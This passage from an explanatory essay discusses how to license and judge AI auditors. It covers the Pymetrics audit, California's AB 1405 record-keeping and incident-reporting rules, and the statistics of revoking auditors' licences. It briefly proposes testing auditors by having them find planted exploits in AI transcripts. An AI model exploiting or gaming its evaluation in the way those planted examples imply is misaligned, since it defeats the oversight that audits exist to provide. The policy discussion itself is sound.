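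In 2020 the hiring firm Pymetrics paid computer scientists to audit its algorithm. They found that it selected roughly equal proportions of men and women and of different racial groups, but the audit didn't establish whether it picked the most qualified candidates. A client who knew only that the system had passed an audit could easily have assumed that it did.

O'Shaughnessy's objection is strongest when the minimum requirement is paperwork. If a licence required only a written procedure, an auditor could copy a good one without learning to apply it. Meeting the minimum would take some skill if candidates had to find planted exploits in unfamiliar transcripts. Apprenticeship also has a minimum, since a supervisor can sign off a year of experience without correcting any of the trainee's judgements.

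California's rules might eventually let researchers check extrapolation. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. Developers already have to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the November recommendations would expand this reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Researchers could link the two sets of records to see which auditors had approved systems that later failed. But the law doesn't provide for this, and the auditors hold most of the records.

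Even with the records, one auditor's history would reveal little about how careful that auditor is. Suppose that 5% of the systems a careful auditor approves later fail badly, compared with 10% for a careless one, and that each auditor has approved 30 systems. If a regulator revoked licences after three failures, about 19% of careful auditors and 59% of careless ones would lose theirs. Pooling the records of many auditors would show much sooner whether those with a particular kind of training did better, although they might also have had easier systems to judge.
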